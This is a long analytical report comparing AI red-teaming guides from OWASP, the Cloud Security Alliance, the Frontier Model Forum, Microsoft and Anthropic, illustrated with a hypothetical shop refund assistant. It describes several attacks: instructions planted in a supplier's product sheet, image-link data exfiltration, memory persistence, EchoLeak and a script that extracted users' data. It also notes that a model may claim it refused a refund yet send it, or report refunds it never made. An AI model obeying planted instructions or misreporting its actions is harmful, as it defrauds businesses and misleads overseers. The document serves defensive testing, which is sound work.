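The implementation phase covers what the shop puts directly around the model. Testers might switch languages to evade the filter, or contaminate the documents the assistant retrieves. This phase also includes the phishing link in the table, which is adapted from an OWASP scenario, and the line planted in a supplier's product sheet. The checklist for this phase also covers tools, including whether the assistant can call one it has no permission to use.

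In the system phase, testers attack components other than the model and the connections between them. They check whether any software runs the model's output as code, whether a supplier's library is safe, and whether an attacker can run up the shop's bills with expensive requests. OWASP justifies this wider testing by citing attacks on Microsoft Copilot presented at the 2024 Black Hat conference. Most of these attacks reached sensitive data through weak search permissions rather than weaknesses in the model, much as the Japan AI Safety Institute's testers reached a confidential document by asking for it.

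In the runtime phase, testers look for staff who trust the assistant too much, agents that make decisions a person should make, and actions that nobody can trace back to an input. The twelve agent tasks come from a separate guide, then in draft, which OWASP later developed with the Cloud Security Alliance. In one task, testers suppress alerts to see whether the person who is supposed to intervene finds out. In another, they take over one agent and measure how far the damage spreads. Each task has its own deliverables, usually logs, findings and recommendations.

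OWASP says it lists deliverables "for each phase" but gives them only for the model. Its general reporting advice is that every finding should include the test case, the evidence, the impact, a proposed fix and a severity rating. This helps somewhat, but the advice doesn't tell testers to say which phase a finding came from. A consultant could therefore give the shop five reports on the model, which the shop can't change, and only one page on the parts it can change.

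### What counts as a finding

Like the Japan AI Safety Institute, OWASP advises testers to repeat each attempt and set a threshold for success in advance. For example, it says testers should flag a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts as a possible vulnerability. They also have to distinguish the effect of an attack from the model's ordinary mistakes.

If an attempted prompt injection triggers no alert, OWASP also wants the red team to report that as a gap in the organisation's defences. OWASP treats this as good practice, while the Japan AI Safety Institute includes the same idea in its definition of red teaming.

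When an attack works on the model, testers try it again in the later phases to see whether it still works in the real application. In OWASP's example, an attacker gets the model to write a link to an image on the attacker's server, with private data in the web address. When the customer's browser fetches the image, it sends the data to the attacker. Controls on the model's output can block such links, and the surrounding software can clean up web addresses before displaying them. Testing both levels shows how much risk remains.

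Some tests can skip the model. It may be quicker to test an abusive-language filter on abusive sentences written by hand than to get the model to produce them. A pass at the model level therefore doesn't show whether the shop's filter works.

### Loose wording with little effect

OWASP first defines a large language model strictly, as one that takes in and produces language, but then uses "LLM" for any model that generates new content, including images, plans and actions. This is mostly harmless, because OWASP tells testers to adapt their techniques to the types of input and output and to test every type the model supports. If a report uses the term without that advice, however, readers may not be able to tell which types were tested. For example, if customers can upload photos of damaged goods, an attacker could hide instructions in a photo, and readers can't tell from "we red-teamed the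 LLM" whether testers tried this attack.

The guide's broad use of "LLM" also leads to a contradiction. It says an "LLM" may output actions, but several pages later it says language models by themselves "can't take actions". The second statement is more useful to testers because the scaffolding carries out the actions.

That statement introduces a definition of agents credited to Harrison Chase, co-founder of LangChain, which makes a framework for building them. In this definition, an agent is a system that receives a broad task, uses an LLM as its "reasoning engine" to choose each step, and carries out the steps. Like CAISI's definition, it excludes a bare model. It sets no minimum number of tools and no condition on human approval, so configuration C easily meets it.

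A framework developer naturally sees an agent as something that starts with a task and ends with an action. This view leaves out what the agent reads along the way, which is where planted instructions get in. The omission does little damage in practice because OWASP's checklists cover poisoned documents and other outside data in detail, but a tester who worked from the definition alone would be less prepared for these attacks.

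OWASP also uses the word "phase" loosely. Elsewhere in the guide, it calls the four phases "areas" or "aspects", and it explains that teams will not carry them out all at once or in a fixed order. They are closer to levels of testing. The Japan AI Safety Institute's three stages, by contrast, follow one another.

### Wording that changes the test

The third area is "infrastructure assessment" in the summary but "system" in the blueprint, where infrastructure is only one of three parts, alongside integration and supply chain. A security firm that worked from the summary could test the shop's servers thoroughly and never check what happens when the model's output reaches the payment service. OWASP (2025) advertised the guide as covering "system integration pitfalls", so it probably intended the blueprint's wider definition. But the summary is also the text on OWASP's download page, and many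 buyers will read only that.

OWASP's use of "system" causes a bigger problem because most of the bodies covered so far use "AI system" to mean the whole product. ISO/IEC's "system testing", for example, covers the complete assistant. OWASP's system phase, as the blueprint first describes it, concentrates on components other than the model. The later checklist adds filters and retrieval, which overlap with the implementation phase. An OWASP "system test" might therefore include or omit the shop's written instructions, depending on which page the tester followed. It does not replace the end-to-end attack that the Japan AI Safety Institute asks for.

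Putting agents in the runtime phase also has consequences. The other three phases are named after *what* the testers attack, whereas "runtime" describes *when* something goes wrong. A prompt injection happens at runtime too. The result is that OWASP scatters the tests of the refund tool:

- Implementation includes the tool's access limits and the security of the calls to it.
- System includes "excess agency", where a model can do more than its job requires.
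- Runtime includes changed goals, corrupted memory, attacks through other agents, and decisions that needed a human.

The name of the fourth phase, runtime, could lead the shop to mistake it for a check on staff behaviour after launch and buy only the first three. The shop would then learn whether the assistant can call a forbidden tool, but perhaps not whether an attacker can use a permitted one for a new purpose. Skipping the runtime phase would matter more for configuration D, since that phase contains most of the tests between agents. OWASP advises red teaming from the start of development, so the guide gives no reason to wait until launch.

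OWASP's most important choice is to argue that red teaming must "expand the definition of adversary to include the model itself", along with its output. Testers then have to consider affected users as well as attackers. For example, one red team asked a carmaker's Japanese chatbot about legal alcohol limits in Japanese and English. The chatbot based its English answer on the laws of English-speaking countries. A driver in Japan who believed it could have broken the law, even though no attacker was involved.

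OWASP's guide also covers the honest customer who gets the wrong deadline for returns. The Japan AI Safety Institute's exercise missed this case because it took only an attacker's viewpoint. Sinha and colleagues, who define red teaming as emulating an adversary, would presumably object that asking a chatbot a plain question doesn't do that. They have a point about the term "red teaming", since OWASP writes of a model that "attacks users" but its examples are mistakes, such as insecure code that a programmer trusts.

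For an agent, though, treating the model as an adversary is useful. Testers can assume that the model will, for whatever reason, request the worst refund it can, and check whether the payment service would issue it. This tests the limits around the model without first finding a prompt that causes such a request.

### What the 2026 documents change

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* appeared on 20 October 2026. It has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers models, applications, multimodal interfaces and agents.

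The manual uses "phase" to mean a step in an exercise and treats the choice of target separately. This improves on the 2025 guide, in which "runtime" mixed the two. Listing multimodal interfaces separately also makes testers less likely to overlook inputs such as the customer's photo. However, OWASP now has two sets of phases, so a vendor could take a bare model through all eight of the manual's phases and report that it had completed "every OWASP phase".

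The security company NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to the manual, described the draft in July while it was open for public comment. Mapping the attack surface means finding every point where someone can reach or influence the system, and the boundaries between what is trusted and what isn't. The shop's map would show the chat window, the folder of product sheets and the payment service. The persistence phase tests whether an attack can outlast one conversation by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. For example, a planted line might make the assistant record that a certain customer never needs approval, which could lead to the refund a week later.

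The draft also went further than the 2025 guide on deliverables. Testers pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it, and developers rerun successful attacks whenever they change the software. Scores include the attack success rate and pass@k, which usually means the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. NeuralTrust sells AI security and one of its attack techniques appears in the manual's appendix, so its praise should carry less weight. However, its description of the contents is specific and consistent with OWASP's summary.

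*AI Red Teaming*, a page on OWASP's website, defines the practice more briefly as "adversarially probing AI systems to find failures before attackers do". Its five main kinds of test include attacks on agents and attacks that spread between agents, which the 2025 guide places in its runtime phase. The page also says that AI red teamers, unlike conventional ones, do not run port scans, a routine way of finding openings in a server. The 2025 guide's system phase, however, includes conventional red teaming of the servers that host the model. Sinha and colleagues found that published AI red teams already neglect such work, and the website's definition would exclude it.

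On the same page, the question is whether "an attacker" can make a system act against its constraints. This wording no longer covers cases where the model itself is the adversary or where the user is an honest customer.

### Two lists of ten risks

OWASP now publishes separate Top 10 lists for LLM applications and agentic applications. OWASP (2026) announced that the latest LLM list draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion, and that it maps its risks to the agentic list. Using both sources gives stronger evidence about which problems occur in practice than polling experts alone, though unreported incidents can't affect the ranking.

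The two lists don't cleanly separate models from agents. Excessive agency ranks third on the *LLM* list, according to Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, which supports the project, yet Bargury explains the risk by describing an agent with real tools and permissions. Configuration A can't have this flaw because it is a bare model with no tools. The refund assistant falls under both lists, and a vendor that claims to have tested "against the OWASP Top 10" should say which list it used. Neither list is a test plan, so someone still has to decide whether to look for excessive agency in the tool's permissions, the approval step or the messages between two agents.

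OWASP has also written criteria for buyers to evaluate vendors. The criteria, described on OWASP's *Red Teaming* page, cover both firms that offer red teaming as a service and automated testing tools. The two are worth treating separately because, according to the 2025 guide, the common tools typically specialise in standalone models or web interfaces. A buyer that buys only a tool may get a good test of configuration A but little evidence about configuration C.

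In September the project added the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, a table that links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and frameworks from NIST and ISO. The shop could use it to find which controls address a poisoned product sheet. But the crosswalk doesn't match the frameworks' terms to one another, so it doesn't show whether OWASP and the EU mean the same thing by "system."

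OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page still lists the 2025 guide, below the manual, with no sign that one replaces the other. A report can use both by giving the step and the level. For example, planting the line in the product sheet would be "exploitation, implementation level", and the false note that the assistant keeps in its memory would be "persistence, agent level".

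## The Cloud Security Alliance's guide for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry organisation, published a guide specifically for agents, whereas OWASP included its agent tests in the runtime phase of a general guide. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) groups its tests into twelve threat categories and leaves the testing of bare models to others. It never formally defines an agent, and the threats in half of its categories can also affect products that aren't agents.

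### Authors and date

Huang (2025), the lead author, credits about 50 contributors and reviewers. The project began inside the company DistributedApps.ai and built on a public list of top threats to AI agents, which Huang had created using research started by Vishwas Manral of Precize. One of the Alliance's working groups then adopted the project jointly with the OWASP AI Exchange, and the credits include six of the Exchange's leads.

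The Alliance's download page dates the guide to 28 May 2025, and the publisher's own date is the one to use. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* covered it as new in June, under a slightly different title. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, an online summary, dates it to August, but nothing on the Alliance's page supports that date.

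### From a single reply to a continuing task

Huang contrasts agentic AI with generative AI, which mostly handles single exchanges in which the model responds to a user's prompt and does nothing further. Agentic AI works by itself "over extended periods". It can plan, reason, act on other systems, co-ordinate several actions or agents, and adapt to feedback. For example, a generative application asked to summarise the latest research on quantum computing writes text. An agent asked to watch for a breakthrough in error correction searches databases, stores what it finds, checks again later and sends an alert.

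Huang acknowledges that both kinds of system are unpredictable, but argues that an agent's "persistent, decision-making autonomy" calls for a different kind of testing. The shop example shows why this distinction is sensible. If configuration B gives a customer the wrong returns deadline, the mistake affects only that conversation. If the refund assistant saves the wrong deadline in its memory, it could make bad refund decisions for weeks. Testers have to repeat each attack on either system because the results are unpredictable, but with an agent they also have to watch what it does afterwards because the effects can persist.

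Huang departs from this reasoning in a later passage, which gives unpredictability itself as a reason to red-team agents. That argument would apply equally well to a chatbot. Huang also made it to ReversingLabs, a software security company.

Some products also fall between the two sides of the contrast. Configuration B can hold a long conversation and read documents, so it does more than handle single exchanges, but it takes no actions. Configuration C takes actions, but may finish a refund in thirty seconds. Huang lists what agents can do without saying which abilities a product must have to count as one. C is easier to classify under CAISI's definition, which requires a generative model, scaffolding and tools.

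A year later the Alliance was still working on a definition. Its draft *AI Agents*, open for comment until 10 July 2026, describes "AI agent" as one of the "least precisely defined concepts" in the field and draws on definitions from NIST, ISO/IEC and OWASP, among others. The Alliance's *Levels of Autonomy* points out that the term might mean a chatbot that suggests replies for a person to review, or a system that changes live software by itself. Many of the guide's tests would be pointless on such a chatbot because it has no permissions to abuse.

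### The twelve categories

Huang doesn't sort the categories by level. The table below does, according to the simplest target in which each problem can occur.

| Category, in plain words | Simplest target | A version at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the goal or instructions | Model | A customer's wording turns "handle returns" into "refund everyone" |
| Exploiting made-up output | Model | The assistant invents a 60-day returns policy |
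| Poisoning what it learns or looks up | Model | Someone corrupts the training data or a product sheet |
| Exhausting resources | Model | A flood of long requests runs up the bill |
| Tampering with suppliers' components | Model | The shop installs a model whose weights someone has altered |
| Manipulating memory and context | System | One customer's address appears in another's chat |
| Hijacking permissions and control | Agent | An outsider sends commands to the refund assistant |
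| Cutting out the checker | Agent | Refunds pass the daily limit and no one gets an alert |
| Misusing critical systems | Agent | An agent that runs the warehouse switches off an alarm |
| Hiding who did what | Agent | The logs don't show what triggered a refund |
| Spreading damage from one compromised part | Several agents | An attacker moves from the product-search agent to the refund agent |
| Exploiting trust between agents | Several agents | A fake message poses as the approving agent |

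Some of these placements are debatable. Corrupt training data can damage a model on its own, but a poisoned product sheet matters only once the shop adds retrieval. A single agent connected to several services can also spread damage, though most of Huang's tests in that category concern spread between agents.

Six of the twelve problems need neither tools nor a second agent, but tools make their consequences worse. The invented returns policy is only a false answer in configuration A. In C it can lead to a payment, and in D the approving agent may accept it as fact. Huang includes a test for this, in which testers feed a made-up output from one task into the next and check whether the error spreads. The phrase "we tested for hallucination" in a report could therefore refer to that test or to a few questions put to a bare model.

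The categories are also broader than Huang's account of red teaming, which involves "simulating adversarial attacks" to find weaknesses in agents. Several tests simulate a power cut, a network failure or a slow human response, which are worth testing for but can happen without an adversary.

### One category from aim to fix

Huang gives each category an aim and divides it into smaller tests, most with steps to follow. For hijacked permissions and control, the aim is to find weaknesses that let an agent take unauthorised actions. One of the seven tests in this category covers temporary permissions.

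Suppose the shop recalls a faulty kettle and raises the assistant's refund limit from £50 to £200 during the recall. The testers give the assistant a real recall refund that needs the higher limit, then try to get it to use that limit on an unrelated order. When the recall ends, they check whether the assistant still has the higher limit.

The evidence is logs showing each attempt and whether the limit held, plus any permissions the shop set up wrongly. The payment service's records are more reliable than the assistant's replies, because a model can write that it has refused a refund and still send the request, or report a refund it never made. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends also sending requests to the software that checks permissions without going through the model.

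A suitable fix is to grant the higher limit for one task at a time and have the payment software withdraw it automatically when the task ends. The testers can then repeat the same attempts. Huang officially leaves fixes out of scope, but the expected results for this category include recommendations on managing roles. Huang asks testers to agree on metrics themselves, such as the share of attempts that succeed or the time it takes to contain a problem. Campus Technology overstated what the guide offers when it reported that each category comes with evaluation metrics and suggested mitigations. Huang also cautions that some tests are emerging practices and may need tools still in development.

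### What to test, and what the guide leaves out

The Cloud Security Alliance tells security teams to test the model's behaviour in isolation, the agent's full workflows, the dependencies between agents, and failures that could happen in real use. At the shop, testers would do the following:

- Put the planted line to the model by itself.
- Follow the line from the product sheet to the refund.
- Check whether the approving agent simply believes what the refund agent tells it.
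- See what happens when the payment service is down, or when the employee who approves refunds is at lunch.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guide covers model weaknesses only as they show up in a working agent. For general model red teaming, Huang refers readers to OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*. Huang also excludes conventional application security testing, except where it overlaps with agent security, as with login checks. A company that used only the Alliance's guide could miss an ordinary flaw in its payment interface.

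Threat modelling is out of scope too, and Huang points to MAESTRO, the Alliance's separate framework for it. Covering it separately is reasonable, but the twelve categories don't replace a threat model. A team that started with the categories might spend as much time on physical equipment as on refund fraud. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to model the threats first.

The Exchange also asks testers to list the threat categories they did not test. This list would show a buyer how much of the guide a vendor had used.

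### Do agents need a separate guide?

Huang told ReversingLabs that agentic AI behaves "less like a program and more like an autonomous operator", so attackers can target its goals, stored knowledge and interactions with other agents, as well as its input. The table partly supports this, since six of the categories can't occur in a bare model or a simple chatbot.

The guide's main follow-up provides stronger evidence. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), another joint project of the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Exchange, assessed a free Microsoft tool that sends attack prompts to a model and scores the replies. PyRIT did well at running long adversarial conversations and recording the results, but it could judge only what the model wrote about using a tool, not whether an agent had used one. It also couldn't track an agent's internal state or test how several agents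 work together. The Alliance rated PyRIT's support for prompt-level tests of agents at 80%, and its support for checking what agents do at 40%. These figures look like rough judgements, but the gap between them is plausible. Huang's guide acknowledges Microsoft as a supporter, so the Alliance had no obvious motive to exaggerate the tool's faults.

The evaluation had a similar weakness, because its listed targets included no live agent. The Alliance connected PyRIT to OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, and to Azure's OpenAI services. A sample results table in the appendix records a vulnerability for the prompt "Grant root access", meaning full control of a computer. A model with no tools cannot grant this access, so the result would show only that it agreed in words. A vendor that ran prompts like this for all twelve categories would still have tested only configuration A.

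The objection to a separate guide is that it splits one practice in two. Some of the evidence comes from Huang, who writes that "Agents should be treated no differently than any other code in production" and lists skills that testers can reuse, such as prompt injection, network security and social engineering. The OWASP AI Exchange, which helped produce the guide, describes agent testing as an extension of its general approach, with the same steps applied to more targets.

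One of Huang's examples also shows how much the two kinds of testing overlap. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain private data by sending an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot processed without any action by the user. Huang presented it to ReversingLabs as agent hijacking, but it was also an indirect prompt injection that leaked data, and configuration B could have a similar flaw. If separate teams test chatbots and agents with different guides, both may look for this flaw, or each may assume the other has.

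On balance, agents need new tests more than a separate practice. The guide works well as a supplement for a team that has already modelled the threats and tested the model and the conventional software. Its exclusions suggest that Huang expects readers to use it this way. Stuart McClure, chief executive of the security company Qwiet AI, likewise told ReversingLabs that the guide makes analysing an agent's underlying code more important.

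### Additions since 2025

The Alliance lists no revised edition of the guide. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends it as the "primary methodology" for red-teaming agents, but tells teams to add to it. One addition is testing whether an attacker can use a long conversation to get an agent to break a rule it followed on the first turn. Another is testing whether false urgency or approval fatigue can lead a human reviewer to approve a bad action. At the shop, the assistant might send an employee ninety harmless refunds to approve before the fraudulent one. Huang's tests of human oversight mostly check whether alerts arrive and whether people can respond to them, so they could miss an employee who sees the request and approves it out of habit.

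Rosario Mastrogiacomo of Sphere Technology Solutions wanted the guide to cover identity more fully, including agents that take on roles without authorisation. The guide already has tests for this, and for permissions that carry over from one online service to another, but they are scattered across categories. The Alliance's AI security arm has since made identity, authorisation and the co-ordination of agents part of its focus for 2026, according to TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls*. The Alliance can also now assign CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly known software flaws, though only within a narrow scope at first.

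## AI developers and the Frontier Model Forum

The Cloud Security Alliance's guide excludes tests of models on their own, which the companies that train the models are in the best position to run. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that published a definition of red teaming in 2023. The definition covers whole products, but most of the exercises that accompanied it were attacks on models. Anthropic now reports its agent tests separately and in detail, although one product name in its reports can still refer to several targets.

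### One definition and four exercises

The Forum defined red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. It added that red teaming often involves looking for flaws in data, infrastructure and applications as well as in the model's output. The shop's configurations B, C and D clearly fit this definition, and A does too if a model that a company rents out counts as a product.

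The definition doesn't mention an adversary, so an organised set of ordinary questions would qualify, as it would under NIST's glossary. The phrase "harmful capabilities" reflects the concerns of companies that train very capable models. A model that gives expert help with a biological weapon may have no engineering flaw, because it is using knowledge from its training. A shop has little reason to test its refund assistant for this kind of expertise.

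Microsoft's is the most useful of the Forum's four published case studies because the company attacked the same model twice, first as a standalone model and then inside a product. Microsoft learned of OpenAI's GPT-4 in October 2022. More than 20 of its experts, from fields including law, policy, engineering and security, probed the raw model, to which Microsoft had added no safeguards. They wanted to find as many risks and kinds of failure as possible, choose areas for further investigation and start on early safeguards.

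The second exercise tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4. More than 50 experts attacked the application with its safeguards in place. They worked in weekly rounds, each covering the features and risks that mattered most at the time, and passed the results to the teams that measured and reduced those risks. This exercise was more targeted because the first had already produced a list of risks, but the experts still found new ones.

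Microsoft concluded that developers need to test both the model and the applications built on it. The case gives this some support, but the Forum doesn't list the new risks, so readers can't tell how many came from the product and how many were found because there were twice as many testers. "Raw" means that the model lacked Microsoft's additions, but OpenAI may already have trained some restraint into the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft received.

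### Six exercises compared

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reviewed six exercises that organisations had publicly described by early 2024. Four also appear in the Forum's case studies, so Forum members supplied much of the evidence that practice was inconsistent. The table combines details from both sources.

| Exercise | Who attacked | What they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 41 outside experts | Early versions, and the model with safeguards still in development |
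| Microsoft, Bing Chat | More than 50 in-house experts | The product with its safeguards |
| DeepMind, Gopher | Another language model | A model with instructions to hold a conversation |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Biosecurity experts | The model, without the monitoring that Anthropic's public products have |
| Anthropic, Claude 1 | Crowdworkers | A model, through a developer's interface |
| DEF CON competition | Conference attendees | Models from several companies, through an interface |

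The exercises also varied in effort. Two of those that used experts lasted six or seven months, while crowdworkers and conference attendees spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some people with little time kept attacking in the same area because harmful output was easy to get there, which left harder areas untested. In DeepMind's exercise, a model wrote the attacks instead of people. It generated about 500,000 opening questions, and an automated system scored the target's replies.

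Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the six exercises. Anthropic released the most, a set of 38,961 attacks from its crowdworkers. All six exercises found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* also observes that some early work on Bing Chat was closer to open-ended exploration of what the model could do than to stress testing. That description fits Microsoft's first exercise, which still counts as red teaming under the Forum's definition.

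The review argues that red teaming "verges on security theater" when companies offer it as an answer to every safety concern. It doesn't dismiss the practice, since every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The six exercises were chosen because someone had written about them, so they can't establish what was typical, but they do show that leading developers were using one term for very different tests. The review offered its list of questions in response.

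Of the 104 research papers in its survey, 69 dealt only with outputs whose harm people may dispute, such as offensive language, while 19 dealt only with outcomes that almost everyone would call a failure, such as leaking private information. A refund to a fraudster is a failure of the second kind, so the shop would have found less published work to draw on.

### Microsoft's hundred products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which was formed in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It sorts these products into "models", which usually run on a cloud service, and "systems", which build models into assistants, plugins and other applications. It has no separate group for agents, which would count as systems.

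The team describes every attack under five headings, which the shop could use for the line planted in a supplier's product sheet.

| Heading | Meaning | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The refund assistant, with its documents and refund tool |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A dishonest supplier |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps | Hide an instruction in the product sheet, then ask about the product |
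| Weakness | The flaw that lets the attack work | The model obeys text in documents, and the payment service doesn't check the request |
| Impact | The resulting harm | A refund to someone with no right to it |

"System" here can mean a model by itself, so readers can't tell from the word alone what was tested. The heading for weaknesses is more informative because it separates where an attack enters from the flaws that let it succeed. One attack can exploit several weaknesses, and the shop might be able to fix only the one in its payment service.

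The actor can be an ordinary user with no hostile intent, so the scheme covers a customer who gets the wrong returns deadline. In one case, Microsoft's testers asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and counted how often the people in the pictures were men or women. Bullwinkel and colleagues elsewhere describe AI red teaming as emulating real-world attacks on end-to-end systems. This test doesn't fit that description, so Microsoft's practice is evidently broader than the description suggests.

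Their best example of a failure outside the model is a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video file to reach the service's internal resources and gain higher privileges. Microsoft fixed the flaw by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network; retraining the model would not have helped. The testers found the flaw by scanning the application's services, a routine step in conventional security that Sinha and colleagues found missing from AI red-teaming papers.

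Another operation combined weaknesses in the model and the software. The testers used prompts in less widely spoken languages to discover the application's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Testing the model alone might have shown that it followed the hidden instructions, but not that this exposed users' data.

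Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from such cases that attacks on the whole system often work best in practice. They don't say how many of the serious failures they found came from the model rather than the software around it, and they identify a weakness in the model, such as insufficient safety training, in four of their five case studies. The paper is therefore good evidence that testing only models misses serious problems, though it provides weak evidence about how common those problems are.

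### What Anthropic's system card records

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one AI model in two systems because they have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones in areas such as biology and is directly available only to individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced their successors that November, calls Fable and Mythos "models" and also "the same underlying model".

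The two names also change meaning within the card. The summary describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards", but a later passage describes it as having none. In the chapter on harmful requests, "Mythos" can instead mean the model without written instructions, and "Fable" the model in the Claude.ai chat product with that product's instructions. Neither has its full production safeguards in those tests. "We tested Fable 5.1" can therefore refer to the model with those safeguards in one chapter and without them in another. Anthropic generally states the set-up for each test, so a careful reader can work out what the testers attacked.

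| Test | Anthropic's term | What the attacker faced |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in chat | Evaluation | The model alone, and the model in Claude.ai; production safeguards off |
| Outside attempts to get help with cyberattacks | Red teaming | Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on |
| Requests for malicious code | Evaluation | Claude Code, a coding agent, with its standard tools; extra safeguards off |
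| Recorded attacks from public competitions | External red teaming | Agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer; prompt-injection safeguards off |
| Attacks from Shade, an automated attacker | Red teaming tool | Agents that write code or operate a computer; prompt-injection safeguards off, then on |
| Attacks hidden in web pages | Internal evaluation | Claude Cowork, an agent product, using a browser; prompt-injection safeguards off, then on |
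| Running a social media influence campaign | Evaluation | A version with less training to refuse, and simulated social media tools |

The test that Anthropic lists under "External red teaming" is a benchmark, as Anthropic acknowledges below the heading. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, selected 1,804 attacks that contestants had written against other models and replayed them in 37 scenarios. Anthropic's February 2026 card for an earlier model used the clearer heading "External Agent Red Teaming benchmark for tool use", which Anthropic had shortened to "External Red Teaming" by June. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give false reassurance about new attacks, so it also uses attackers that adapt.

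Anthropic's system card has a separate chapter on agents, which distinguishes users who ask an agent to do harm from outsiders who plant instructions in what it reads. The shop could use the same division, since a dishonest customer and a dishonest supplier would need different tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the next card, lists the same chapter and a separate part on prompt injection. Although Anthropic's card is named after a model, it reports tests of specific agent products, which few system cards did when Staufer and colleagues compiled their index. It covers several agents working together less thoroughly, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges for its automated audit of the model's behaviour.

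### When another model answers

Even a clear description of the safeguards may not show which model the testers attacked. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, it can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first of two coding tests, the older model gave 95% of the valid responses to requests meant for Fable. In the second, harder test, 57% of the attacks succeeded before Anthropic turned on its prompt-injection safeguards, and all the successful attacks were against the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable itself answered.

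57% is the relevant figure for someone using the product, because their requests would take the same route. Both 57% and the zero are misleading as measures of the new model, because Fable answered only the requests that the filter let through, and these may have contained the milder attacks. Anthropic's results don't show how Fable would have handled the others.

Differences in configuration also complicate comparisons between companies. On the competition attacks, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against the strongest model from another developer. Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards designed for prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through public services, which may include such safeguards. If they do, the comparison understates Claude's advantage,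 but it doesn't tell a buyer how the models compare without added safeguards.

In cyber tests, Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working attack from it alone. In four sessions, however, the testers obtained one by combining Fable's answers to harmless-looking requests with the work of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. Even so, real attackers can combine models, so testing Fable alone is not enough to determine whether it can help with an attack.

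Accounts of other developers' cards give less detail. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI's spring 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered dedicated red teaming for advanced biological and cyber capabilities, and nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses. OpenAI later added a section on safeguards specific to its developer interface, through which a shop would normally rent the model. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google described its tests briefly in the card for the older Gemini 3 Pro and often withheld the results. He also found several such omissions in Anthropic's card. A buyer who knows only the subject of a test, such as biology, can't tell whether the safeguards were on.

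### Why the shop still has to test

Developers have good reason to red-team a model on its own, because a weakness in it can reappear in every product built on it and only the developer can retrain it for everyone. Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models this way, alternating rounds of red teaming and repair. EU law also requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models.

Criminals can also build their own system around a model, without the safeguards a responsible company would add. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, testers got a language model to assist with a scam and connected it to speech software so that it could talk to a victim. A filter in the shop's assistant would not prevent this, because the scammer wouldn't be using it.

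Some dangers are easiest to measure in a model without safeguards, which outsiders can rarely access. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts in 2023. Anthropic taught them to get past the model's refusals and gave them an interface without its usual monitoring. The shop couldn't arrange such a test and doesn't need to repeat Anthropic's.

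But a model's developer can't test a product that doesn't exist yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patients' medical records, and that mistakes in the medical summaries could do far more harm. GPT-4's history supports their point. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack it in August 2022, and Microsoft's first team examined it again after October, but the testers of Bing Chat still found new risks.

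Written instructions alone can change a test result. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 handled 94.7% of harmful requests safely without instructions and 99.5% with Claude.ai's instructions. The shop would write its own instructions, so neither figure applies to its assistant. It would also have to find out which of Anthropic's other safeguards come with a rented model, since Anthropic says its prompt-injection safeguards run in "many of our products". A company that uses Claude Code as supplied can rely more on Anthropic's tests, at least until it connects the agent to its own data and tools.

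Good information from the developer would make the shop's test cheaper. In Microsoft's second exercise, the team could concentrate on likely problems because the first team had produced a list, but both teams worked for the same company. EU rules don't require the shop's supplier to share its list, so the shop may never see it. But the shop knows its own business, and Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from a possible harm and work backwards to the attack. The shop would start with the most expensive refund the payment service would issue.

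## How test results change with the level tested

The shop would save a lot of work if it could use tests of the underlying model to predict how its refund assistant will behave. For the chatbot, simple arithmetic can provide part of that prediction. Once the assistant reads documents and issues refunds, testing the model alone leaves out most of what the shop needs to know.

### A calculation with invented numbers

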